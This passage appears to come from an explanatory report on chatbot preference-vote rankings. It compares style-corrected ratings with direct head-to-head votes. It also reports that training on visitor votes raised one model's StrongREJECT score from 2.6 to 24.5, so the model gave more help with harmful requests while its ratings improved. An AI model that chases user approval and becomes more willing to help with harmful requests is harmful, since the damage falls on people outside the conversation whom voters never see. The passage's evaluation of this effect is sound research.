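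The comparison between GPT-6 Astra's model and NVIDIA's shows how much the correction matters. After style control, the two were level in both rounds. In a final set of direct comparisons, people chose NVIDIA's model 39 times and Astra's 18 times. A company that wants to know which assistant the public will pick should use the direct comparisons, because the corrected rating estimates how the two would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting, and users will never see them that way.

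The votes also didn't reflect a fault that matters to people outside the conversation. On StrongREJECT, a test of how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, the score of MiniMax's model rose from 2.6 to 24.5 (higher is worse), while visitors rated the model 68 points better than before. Three other models improved on the same test, so training on votes doesn't always have this effect. The agents' instructions hadn't mentioned safety, and a visitor who asks an ordinary question can't see how the chatbot would answer a dangerous one.
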